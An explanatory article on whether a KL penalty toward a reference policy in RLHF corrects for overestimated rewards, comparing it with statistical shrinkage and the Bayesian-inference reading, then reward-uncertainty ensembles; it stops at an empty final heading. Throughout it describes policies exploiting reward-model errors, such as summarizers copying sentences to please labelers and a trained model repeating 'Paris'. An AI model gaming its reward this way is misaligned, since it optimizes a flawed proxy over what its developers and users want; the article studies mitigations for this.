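# Does a KL Penalty Toward a Reference Policy Correct for Overestimated Rewards?

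## What is the KL penalty, and why are noisy rewards overestimated?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people judge to be good. Having people judge every response during training would cost too much, so developers first train a separate reward model to predict those judgments. They then adjust the language model to raise the predicted score. Some responses score high because they are good and some because the reward model overrates them, and training pushes the language model toward both.

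The most common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the language model as it was before this stage of training. The size of the penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Shrinkage, an older statistical remedy for overestimated options, pulls every noisy estimate toward a typical value, and does so more strongly when the noise is larger. The two look related because the penalty can be interpreted in Bayesian terms, with the old model as the prior belief and the reward as evidence. Whether that resemblance justifies the penalty depends on what each one corrects.

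### Policies and reward models

A policy assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model, an action is a whole response y to a prompt, and the policy π gives each possible response a probability π(y). The formulas below apply to one prompt at a time, so the notation omits the prompt.

The true reward r(y) is how good a response really is by the standard the designers care about. Nobody can compute it directly, which is why developers train a reward model. In the usual recipe, which Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of an online course on RLHF, lays out, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these choices to scores. The probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ is

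1 / (1 + exp(−(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)))),

where r̂ is the score. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the scores have no natural zero.

Errors in a reward model can come from the human labels it is trained on. In an early application to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. Labelers chose the best of four texts. On sentiment and one of the summarization tasks, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the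 time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. A reward model fitted to a limited number of such labels will carry some of that disagreement as random error. Other errors are systematic. The summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the article, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

The score r̂(y) is therefore a proxy reward, equal to the true reward plus a reward error: r̂(y) = r(y) + ε(y).

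### KL divergence

The reference policy π₀ is a frozen copy of the language model, usually from just before reinforcement learning begins. The KL divergence of a new policy π from it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

with the sum running over all responses. For each response, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it has become, then average over the responses that the new policy writes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

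Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and that π₀ gives each of them probability 0.5. After training, the policy writes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The divergence is

0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

If the reference policy had given A a probability of 0.01, the KL divergence of the same final policy from it would be 3.82 nats, about ten times as large. If that probability had been zero, the divergence would be infinite.

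The order of the two policies matters, since exchanging them in the first example gives 0.511 nats instead of 0.368. RLHF puts the new policy first, so, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the penalty is large where the new model puts substantial probability on text that was improbable under the reference. Dropping a response adds much less to the penalty. A policy that drops B and always writes A has a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.693 nats, from the even split.

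Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. In practice, developers sample a response from the model in training, compute its log-probability under both models, and take the difference.

### The penalized objective and its optimum

Training with the penalty maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

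the average proxy reward under the new policy minus a charge for the distance travelled. The KL coefficient β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It encourages variety in the model's output, and it keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task itself, because people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Only the second reason concerns reward error, and it is the one that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for including the penalty. A developer could want the other two effects even with a perfect reward model. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this penalty.

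The objective has an exact solution, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives with a Lagrange multiplier. The probabilities must sum to one, so add the term ν(Σπ(y) − 1) to the objective and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r̂(y) − β·(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + ν = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives π₀(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β) times a constant that is the same for every response. The constant has to make the probabilities sum to one, so

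π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β).

This is the tilted policy. *EXACT* (2026) notes that the objective is strictly concave, so no other policy does as well. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, extends the result to infinitely many responses, provided that Z is finite, which holds whenever the reward has an upper limit. His proof uses an identity between KL divergences instead of calculus, an approach that leads to the Bayesian reading. He also traces the formula to control theory in the 2000s and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

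At the optimum, r̂(y) − β·ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) has the same value, β·ln Z, for every response. If one response has a higher estimated reward than another, its ratio π*(y)/π₀(y) is also higher, by just enough that the difference in penalty cancels the difference in reward.

The effect of β is easiest to see in the ratio of two responses, where Z drops out:

π*(A)/π*(B) = (π₀(A)/π₀(B)) · exp((r̂(A) − r̂(B))/β).

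Let A score one point higher than B. The table gives the probability of A under the tilted policy for two different reference policies.

| β | If π₀(A) = 0.5 | If π₀(A) = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.027 |
| 0.455 | 0.900 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.996 |

The policy stays close to the reference policy π₀ when β is large. When β is small, it puts nearly all its probability on the response with the highest proxy reward, even if π₀ generates that response only once in a hundred samples. A response with probability zero under π₀ keeps probability zero at every β.

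Two properties of the formula matter when comparing it with statistics. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the result, which suits a reward model whose scores have no natural zero. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little without knowing the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale by normalizing their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the reference policy.

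In practice, training only approximates the tilted policy. Sampling from it exactly would require summing over every possible continuation of the text, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences from the reference, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a target.

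Lowering β always raises the tilted policy's average proxy reward, but the true reward can rise at first and then fall, as Khalaf and colleagues describe.

### The optimizer's curse

A reward model can be right on average and still overrate the responses that training selects. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general form of this problem in decision analysis. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero for any given option, the chosen options turn out worse on average than their estimates. The winner's curse in auctions is similar, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

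Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

r̂(a) − r(a) ≥ r̂(a) − r(b) ≥ r̂(b) − r(b).

The first step holds because b is at least as good as a, and the second holds because a has the highest estimate. The last quantity is the error in b's estimate, which averages zero because the true values alone determine which option is b. The overestimate for a therefore averages zero or more, and it averages exactly zero only if the analyst never picks a wrong option.

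The size of the curse depends on the number of options. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options that all have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The excess grows more slowly as options are added, and would reach about 3.2 with a thousand.

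Real differences between the options weaken the effect, because they make the right choice easier to spot. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, and errors with a standard deviation of one. Their first simulation of this case was faulty. Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, raises the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 at Δ = 1 and from 0.05 to 0.21 at Δ = 2. The overestimate therefore shrinks more slowly as Δ grows than the original figures suggested. At Δ = 2, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time.

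Positive correlation between the errors also reduces overestimation. If every option has the same error, the ranking is correct and the winner's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. A reward model can therefore overrate all responses to a prompt equally without affecting the choice among them, because only errors that differ between responses can change their ranking.

The comparison with the KL penalty is easier if the true values vary too. Suppose there are ten options whose true values and errors are all independent and standard normal. Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error, so the estimates have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18. True values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so on average half of any estimate comes from the true value and half from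 the error. The option with the highest estimate therefore has an average true value of about 1.09.

That gap of 1.09 is an error in the forecast, not in the choice. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of selection from randomized experiments, separates this error from regret, which is the true value of the best option minus that of the chosen one. In the ten-option example, the best option averages 1.54, so the regret is 0.45. In the paper's simulations, no single correction was best on every measure, and where the choice of method made a difference, uncorrected estimates gave the lowest regret. Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) also locates the curse in the optimistic estimate and not in the decision. Picking at random from the ten options would average zero, so following the noisy estimates is still much better.

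### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about a true value and to combine it with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before the analysis. If the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the errors are normal with mean zero and variance σ², Bayes' rule gives

posterior mean = m + λ(r̂ − m), with λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

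The posterior mean is an average of the estimate, weighted in proportion to 1/σ², and the prior mean, weighted in proportion to 1/τ², so the more precise of the two counts for more. The estimate's weight, λ, is 0.8 when the noise has half the standard deviation of the true values and 0.2 when it has twice the standard deviation. In the example with ten options, m is 0 and λ is 0.5, so the winning estimate of 2.18 shrinks to 1.09, which is what the option is worth on average.

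The formula for a single option also works for the option chosen as the best of several, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains why. A posterior mean is the average true value given all the estimates, and the choice depends only on those estimates. Learning which option was chosen therefore adds no information beyond the estimates, and the average disappointment is zero.

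If every option has the same prior and the same noise, shrinkage pulls all the estimates toward m by the same factor, so their order and the resulting decision stay the same. Unequal noise can reverse the order. With m = 0 and τ = 1, an estimate of 2 with error standard deviation 0.5 shrinks to 1.6, while an estimate of 3 with error standard deviation 2 shrinks to 0.6. The option with the lower original estimate is the better choice. In such cases, choosing by posterior mean gives better results on average, as well as more accurate forecasts.

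In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. In a separate check on 16 questions, the best rewrites' measured advantage over their competitors was 5.0 points too high on average. Multiplying it by an estimated factor of the same form as λ brought it within 0.6 points of the held-out figure. Although this correction made the estimates more accurate, none of the acceptance rules they tested, including Bayesian ones, beat keeping whatever scored best over whole runs.

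The remedy also depends on an accurate prior. The proof of zero disappointment assumes that the true values come from the distribution the analyst wrote down, and Ben-Haim asks where an analyst is supposed to get it. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably even more so after selection. A common solution is to estimate m and τ² from the whole collection of options. *SAGE* (2026) does this for a set of changes to a model's prompts. The true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88 percentage points, against a typical measurement error of 3.05. That puts λ at about 0.28, which means nearly three quarters of a typical change's apparent lead over the average was noise.

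The tilted policy and the posterior mean both start from a default, π₀ for the policy and m for the mean. The proxy reward moves each away from its default by an amount that depends on β for the policy and λ for the mean. But shrinkage changes the estimates of value. It cuts 2.18 to 1.09 and, when the estimates are equally noisy, doesn't change which response is chosen. The KL penalty changes how often the policy writes each response and leaves the estimates unchanged. λ also depends on the noise variance σ², whereas developers choose β, and the formula for the tilted policy has no noise term. Are the two still the same correction?

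## In what sense is KL-penalized training Bayesian inference?

The formula for the tilted policy looks like Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r̂(y)/β) as the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the match is exact by defining an event with this likelihood and proving that training with the penalty approximates the posterior. The result is mathematically sound, but its prior is a distribution over responses, not rewards, which limits what the result implies about reward error.

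### Distribution collapse

Korbak and colleagues first consider training without a KL penalty. A policy that maximizes only average reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. In practice, the policy's text becomes repetitive and less fluent, and they cite examples from translation, summarization, story generation and code.

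Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman demonstrated the problem in 2021 with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. The trained model repeated the word as often as it could, even though a single mention earned the full reward. Because all texts containing the word earn the same reward, a policy that produces a variety of them scores no better on the unpenalized objective than one that produces the same one every time. With the penalty, the optimal policy keeps these texts in the same proportions to one another as the reference policy does, and makes texts without the word rarer relative to them by a factor of exp(1/β).

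The collapse argument is a case for variety, one of the three reasons Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalty. Korbak and colleagues write that even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a language model that generates only the single best text. They accept that someone who asks for a translation or a summary may want just one good answer, but add that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and that the single most probable output is often poor. Because the argument would be equally strong with a perfect reward model, it is no evidence that the penalty corrects a faulty one.

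### The reward as a likelihood

The derivation introduces a yes-or-no variable O, the optimality variable, where O = 1 means "optimal". By definition, the probability that O = 1 given a response y is

p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r̂(y)/β).

Probabilities cannot exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. If the rewards have an upper limit, subtracting it from every reward meets this condition without changing the tilted policy. Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 in their proof and treat other values of β as a rescaling of the reward.

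With the reference policy as the prior over responses, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | O = 1) = π₀(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z, with Z = p(O = 1).

This is the tilted policy. The constant Z is now the probability that a response from the reference policy is optimal.

Korbak and colleagues illustrate O with offensive text. Let the reward be the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and let β be 1, so that the likelihood equals that probability. Suppose the reference policy writes response A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and that A has a 0.5 chance of being inoffensive and B a 0.9 chance. On average, 100 samples contain 60 copies of A, of which 30 are inoffensive, and 40 copies of B, of which 36 are inoffensive. B makes up 36 of the 66 inoffensive samples, or 54.5%, which is its probability under the tilted policy. Sampling from the reference policy and keeping each response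 with probability equal to its likelihood therefore gives the same distribution as ideal training, though it is slow when few samples are kept.

### Why training approximates the posterior

Let π* be the posterior. Substituting its formula into the definition of KL divergence gives, for any policy π,

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π₀) − E_π[r̂]/β + ln Z.

Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

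The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so any change to the policy that raises the penalized objective J also brings the policy closer to the posterior, as measured by KL(π‖π*). J is highest when the policy equals the posterior. The penalty uses a different divergence, which measures the distance from the reference policy. The table shows both divergences for three policies in the example above.

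| Policy | Probability of B | Average reward | KL from reference | J | KL from posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.400 | −0.458 | 0 | −0.458 | 0.043 |
| Tilted policy | 0.545 | −0.373 | 0.043 | −0.416 | 0 |
| Always B | 1 | −0.105 | 0.916 | −1.022 | 0.606 |

Korbak and colleagues reach the identity through variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too complicated to compute. The method takes a distribution that is easier to handle, here the language model in training, and adjusts it to be as close to the posterior as possible. They start from the log-probability of O = 1 and multiply and divide by π(y) inside the sum. Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, then gives

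ln p(O = 1) = ln Σ π(y)·(π₀(y)/π(y))·exp(r̂(y)/β) ≥ E_π[r̂]/β − KL(π‖π₀).

The right-hand side is J(π)/β. Statisticians call it the evidence lower bound, and its shortfall from the left-hand side is exactly KL(π‖π*).

The identity holds only when the objective includes the penalty. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out that it therefore does not apply to all reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Even with the penalty, the trained policy may not match the posterior exactly, because training can stop early or the network may be unable to represent the posterior.

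Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and they note that either can fail without the other. Reward error makes the target wrong. If r̂ is too high for a response, the posterior gives that response too much probability, and better training only brings the policy closer to the wrong target.

### Control as inference

Treating decisions as inference is older than RLHF. Korbak and colleagues credit a framework called control as inference, which Sergey Levine set out in a 2018 tutorial. In this framework, one assumes that an agent's behavior is optimal and infers which actions the agent takes. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, trace the framework to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and Toussaint and Storkey in 2006.

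Hwang and colleagues use the result to steer agents built on proprietary language models, whose weights outsiders cannot train. They apply it to trajectories instead of single responses, where a trajectory is the whole sequence of states an agent passes through during a task. The prior is the unmodified agent's distribution over trajectories. Their program runs 15 attempts in parallel. At chosen steps, a smaller trained model predicts how much more reward each attempt will earn, and the program resamples the attempts, which tends to duplicate promising ones and drop poor ones. With exact predictions and enough attempts, the remaining attempts would follow the tilted policy.

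Hwang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-15, which runs 15 independent attempts and keeps the one with the highest reward. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, their method scored 0.488 against 0.403 for best-of-15 on a simulated shopping site, and 0.673 against 0.616 on simulated science experiments. With the stronger GPT-5.1 on a crafting game, their method did worse than best-of-15, at 0.790 against 0.889, and they suspect that it discarded some good attempts. The experiments show that sampling can make practical use of the posterior without training the agent. They do not test reward error, because Hwang and colleagues both selected and graded the attempts using rewards supplied by the environments. They leave open the effect of errors in a learned reward model.

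Random outcomes also complicate the Bayesian account. In a forum comment, Korbak noted that exact inference over trajectories has an "optimism bias", because it assumes favorable outcomes from the environment. Suppose that β is 1, that a safe action always earns −1, and that a gamble earns 0 or −5 with equal probability. The safe action has the higher average reward, −1 compared with −2.5. But its likelihood of being optimal is exp(−1), or 0.37, while the gamble's is the average of exp(0) and exp(−5), or 0.50. Starting from an even prior, Bayes' rule gives the gamble a probability of 58%. KL-penalized training would give it 18%, because the policy controls only the choice of action and not the outcome of the gamble.

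Much of Levine's tutorial deals with this problem. It does not arise for a single response with a known score, but it can when the score is uncertain. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, by O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, identifies another shortcoming of the approach. It does not account for what an agent could learn from its actions, which matters as well as reward when the agent does not yet know how its environment works.

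### What the prior describes

Shrinkage and KL-penalized training both apply Bayes' rule, but to different unknowns.

| | Shrinkage | KL-penalized training |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | True reward r(y) of each response | Which response an optimal model would give |
| Prior | Normal distribution with mean m and variance τ² | Reference policy π₀ |
| Evidence | The noisy estimate r̂(y) | The assumption that O = 1 |
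| Likelihood | Normal, with error variance σ² | exp(r̂(y)/β) |
| Result | Posterior mean of r(y) | Tilted policy |

In the offensive-text example, the prior probability of 0.6 for A measures how often the reference policy writes A, not how good A is. A prior probability can be high for a common mistake and very low for an unusually good answer.

The KL column also has no counterpart to σ², because the derivation treats r̂ as exact. In the earlier example, shrinkage ranks the response with a precise estimate of 2 above the one with a noisy estimate of 3. But if the reference policy writes both responses equally often and β is 1, the tilted policy gives the response with the estimate of 3 73% of the probability, however noisy that estimate is.

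*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), the doctoral thesis of the paper's lead author, describes alignment as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about human preferences. During KL-penalized training, however, the only "evidence" is the assumption that O = 1. Human judgments enter only through the reward model, which condenses them into one score per response and does not record how many judgments support it. The posterior therefore does not take the strength of the human evidence into account, although the thesis's description could suggest that it does.

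Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their 2022 paper. They write that they take the reward model as given, although it is always a proxy with errors that a policy can exploit. They also say that the Bayesian perspective offers little guidance on hyperparameters such as β, which developers choose before training.

### β as a power on the likelihood

Reward error can still be brought in indirectly, through β. The likelihood can be written as exp(r̂(y)) raised to the power 1/β. Setting β = 0.1 therefore has the same effect as observing ten independent pieces of evidence, each with likelihood exp(r̂(y)), while β = 10 gives one such piece a tenth of its weight. In the offensive-text example, the likelihood favors B over A by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1, about 357 at β = 0.1, and 1.06 at β = 10. As β approaches zero, the update becomes infinitely strong, as though the ranking of responses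 by proxy reward were certain.

Statisticians also raise likelihoods to a power, which is called tempering. Ordinary Bayesian updating assumes that the likelihood is correct, and when it is wrong, the posterior can concentrate heavily on a poor answer. For such cases, Peter Grünwald recommends a power below one, chosen by how well the resulting posterior predicts data. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker developed a more general form of updating that needs no likelihood. It multiplies the prior by exp(−w × loss), where the loss measures how badly an option fits the evidence and w sets how much the evidence counts. If the loss is the negative of the proxy reward and w is 1/β, this is the formula for the tilted policy.

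By this analogy, a less trustworthy reward should have a lower power and therefore a larger β. The penalty should change in this direction if it is to act like shrinkage, but the analogy does not determine how much larger β should be.

Tempering in statistics raises the likelihood to a power. The natural default is a power of one, which is right when the likelihood is right, and doubts about the likelihood justify a lower power. β = 1 is not a natural default in the same way, because a reward model's scores usually have no fixed scale. The exception is when the reward is a log-probability, as in the offensive-text example.

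Statisticians can also use data to choose the power, but in KL-penalized training O = 1 is assumed and never observed, so there are no predictions about O to check. Developers could collect new human judgments of responses produced with different values of β and keep the best value, but that is ordinary tuning and does not depend on the Bayesian interpretation.

A single power also weakens every score in the same proportion. In the example with estimates of 2 and 3, raising β from 1 to 10 cuts the second response's share from 73% to 52.5%. The first response is the better choice, but no value of β makes it more probable than the second. Tempering can reduce the policy's reliance on the reward model as a whole, but it cannot discount unreliable scores more than reliable ones.

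### The dispute over whether the penalty is a hack

Korbak and his coauthors also posted their result on two online forums for AI safety researchers. They wrote that it gives the KL penalty a principled justification and shows that the penalty is not a hack, but several readers disagreed.

One commenter accepted the mathematics but argued that an optimal action need not be random, and that a model should usually give the output that looks best in light of its beliefs. If developers want ten different answers, they can reward variety directly, and the commenter saw no particular reason to think that staying close to web text would produce the right kind. On this view, the penalty is a shortcut until developers can write down what they want. The commenter still thought it was useful for keeping the policy exploring and for slowing its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. The second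 use concerns reward error, but it relies on developers updating the reward model as the policy changes, which is not part of the Bayesian derivation.

Another reader compared the issue to finding the shortest path through a maze, where the correct path is better than a spread of probability over several good ones. Korbak replied to such criticism that it depends on what the model is for. Closeness to the original distribution may have only instrumental value for a decision-maker that acts in the world, but closeness to human text might be valuable in itself for a system meant to hold knowledge and reason with common sense. Another commenter made a similar point about models meant to predict the world, arguing that the feedback picks out one conditional distribution from the original model and that the penalty makes this interpretation possible.

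That commenter also defended the penalty, arguing that if people never learn to give good feedback on whether a model is telling the truth, staying close to existing data is an important protection against optimizing bad feedback. Korbak agreed that a perfect reward model may be unrealistic. He suggested that web text might already be roughly in line with human preferences, in which case the reward model would need to work only on similar text. He wrote that, as a Bayesian, you "shouldn't trust your reward model blindly, you should still have some ..."

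This is close to the argument for shrinkage, but it goes beyond what the paper proves. Expressing distrust of a reward model requires a prior over rewards, and the paper's prior is over responses. The reference policy can substitute for a prior over rewards only if the responses it is likely to produce tend to be good, which is an empirical assumption about its training text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues (2025) question whether a reference policy trained purely to predict reliably protects against a wrong reward.

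The argument resumed a few months later in the comments on another forum post, *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Buck, 2022). Buck called the KL penalty "kind of unprincipled" and said he would prefer an argument that did not rely on it. LawrenceC replied that the penalty represents a belief that the original model is reasonable and that training should not move too far from it.

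LawrenceC also gave an example in which the penalty works badly when there is a single large error. The reference policy writes a million ordinary sentences and one adversarial sentence, all equally often. Rewards for the ordinary sentences are spread evenly between 0 and 100, but the reward model mistakenly gives the adversarial one 100,000. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 leaves about 10,000 ordinary ones, so the adversarial sentence appears about once in 10,000 samples. This filter is also Bayesian, with the same prior and a likelihood of one above the threshold and zero below it. With the exponential likelihood, β has to be about 7,200 to limit the adversarial sentence to half of the output. At that setting, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more probable than the worst, so the correct scores have almost no effect on the policy.

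## What does the Bayesian reading do with an uncertain reward?

The Bayesian derivation assumes each response has one known score, but a reward model trained on limited data supports a range of plausible scores, wider for some responses than for others. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) includes this range in the derivation. Taken literally, the Bayesian reading then favors responses with uncertain rewards, which is the opposite of guarding against overestimation. The paper obtains a cautious version only by adding an adversary, which is not part of Bayes' rule.

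### Averaging the likelihood over possible rewards

Hahami and colleagues replace the single score of a response with a probability distribution p over its reward, with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the response is optimal now depends on an unknown reward, so they average over it:

p(O = 1 | y) = E[exp(r/β)].

With the reference policy as the prior, the posterior is proportional to π₀(y)·E[exp(r/β)]. Ordinary KL-penalized training would produce the same policy if each response had the effective reward

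r_opt(y) = β·ln E[exp(r/β)].

The Bayesian reading scores a response with uncertain reward r as β log E[exp(r/β)], where β is the weight on the KL penalty. This score is never less than the mean reward μ, because the exponential function curves upward. If the reward is normally distributed with variance σ², the score equals μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises it.

Suppose the reference policy writes two responses equally often, both have a mean reward of 1, and β is 0.25. The first response's reward is certain, and the second's has a standard deviation of 1. The first has an effective reward of 1, and the second has 1 + 1/0.5 = 3. Dividing the difference by β gives 8, so the policy writes the uncertain response e⁸, or about 3,000, times as often as the certain one, although the two are equally good on average. The exponent is σ²/(2β²), which grows quickly as β falls. At β = 1 the factor would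 be only 1.65.

The cause is the assumption that O = 1, meaning that the response was optimal. Optimality is evidence of a high reward, so the update changes the belief about the reward as well as the choice of response. In the example, the belief about the second response's reward rises from 1 to 5, or four standard deviations, although nobody has observed anything that justifies the change.

A normal distribution has no upper limit, so exp(r/β) is not strictly a probability here, as Hahami and colleagues acknowledge. But the optimism also appears with bounded rewards, as in the earlier gamble between 0 and −5.

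Training on the mean reward has no such bias and would give the two equally good responses equal probability. The match between training and inference that Korbak and colleagues proved therefore holds under an uncertain reward only if developers train on the effective reward instead of the mean. Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic formula the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model when robustness is not a concern, but this is true only under the assumed likelihood exp(r/β). A Bayesian who wanted the highest average true reward would score each response by its posterior mean, as in shrinkage, and would have no reason to prefer the uncertain one.

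### Adding an adversary

For a cautious version, Hahami and colleagues turn to distributionally robust optimization, which plans for the worst distribution in the neighborhood of the estimated one. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average reward low, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

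r_rob(y) = min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p)} = −β·ln E[exp(−r/β)].

The minimization has the same form as the policy problem, with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary's best choice is proportional to p(r)·exp(−r/β), which moves probability toward low rewards. For a normal distribution, the minimum is μ − σ²/(2β). The uncertain response in the example now scores −1, and the policy favors the certain one by 3,000 to 1.

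Hahami and colleagues emphasize that the two approaches give the same formula up to a sign. But the sign determines whether uncertainty raises or lowers a response's chances. Bayes' rule gives the plus sign, which raises them, while the minus sign comes from deciding to plan for the worst. The adversary in this worst-case planning acts on the belief about each reward before the policy is chosen, so it adds to whatever protection the ordinary KL penalty provides.

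### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

In practice, the distribution p often comes from an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random seeds or training data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores: taking their mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting λ times their variance from the mean. (This λ is a penalty coefficient, not the shrinkage weight.)

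Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from the pessimistic formula. When β is very large, the penalty for changing p keeps the adversary from changing it, and the effective reward is the mean. When β approaches zero, that penalty vanishes and the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score. For values of β in between, normally distributed scores give the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the variance penalty keeps only the first two terms of an infinite series.

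The table shows how much the missing terms can matter. Eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2, and the other two give it 0, so the mean is 1.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| β | Optimistic effective reward | Pessimistic effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| 0.25 | 1.94 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.16 | −1.60 |

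At β = 0.1, the variance penalty produces a score far below the score from any model in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out this failure but still recommend the variance formula as the default, because small ensembles estimate the later terms badly. The variance estimate is also uncertain, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five models.

### One coefficient for two purposes

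β sets both the penalty for moving the reward distribution away from p in the adversary's problem and the penalty for moving the policy in training. Hahami and colleagues write that the two coefficients need not be equal and that they use one β for simplicity. If the adversary had its own coefficient η, the result for a normally distributed reward would be μ − σ²/(2η), and developers would have to choose η. The claim that the formula fixes the variance penalty without an extra hyperparameter therefore depends on using the same β for both.

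Sharing β also causes a problem when a developer distrusts the reward model. That distrust is a reason to raise β, as the tempering analogy suggested. But raising a shared β weakens the adversary, so the formula subtracts less for uncertainty even though the developer is more worried about it.

The shared coefficient also gives some implausible values of λ. Coste and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 worked best in best-of-n sampling, though many other values worked too. In several of their reinforcement learning runs, β was 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may be making up for poorly calibrated uncertainty.

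In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) keep the two coefficients separate. They also subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance, which is practical because the coefficient on it does not change with the scale of the rewards.

The adversary in the formula above lowers the reward of each response separately, so it can assume the worst about all of them at once, even if no single reward function would be that bad everywhere. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) restricts the adversary to one reward function, chosen from a confidence region and applied to every response, and proves that this is less pessimistic than penalizing responses one by one. The objective also subtracts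 the reward that the same function gives to a set of acceptable reference answers, so an error that raises both rewards equally cancels out.

### What disagreement can detect

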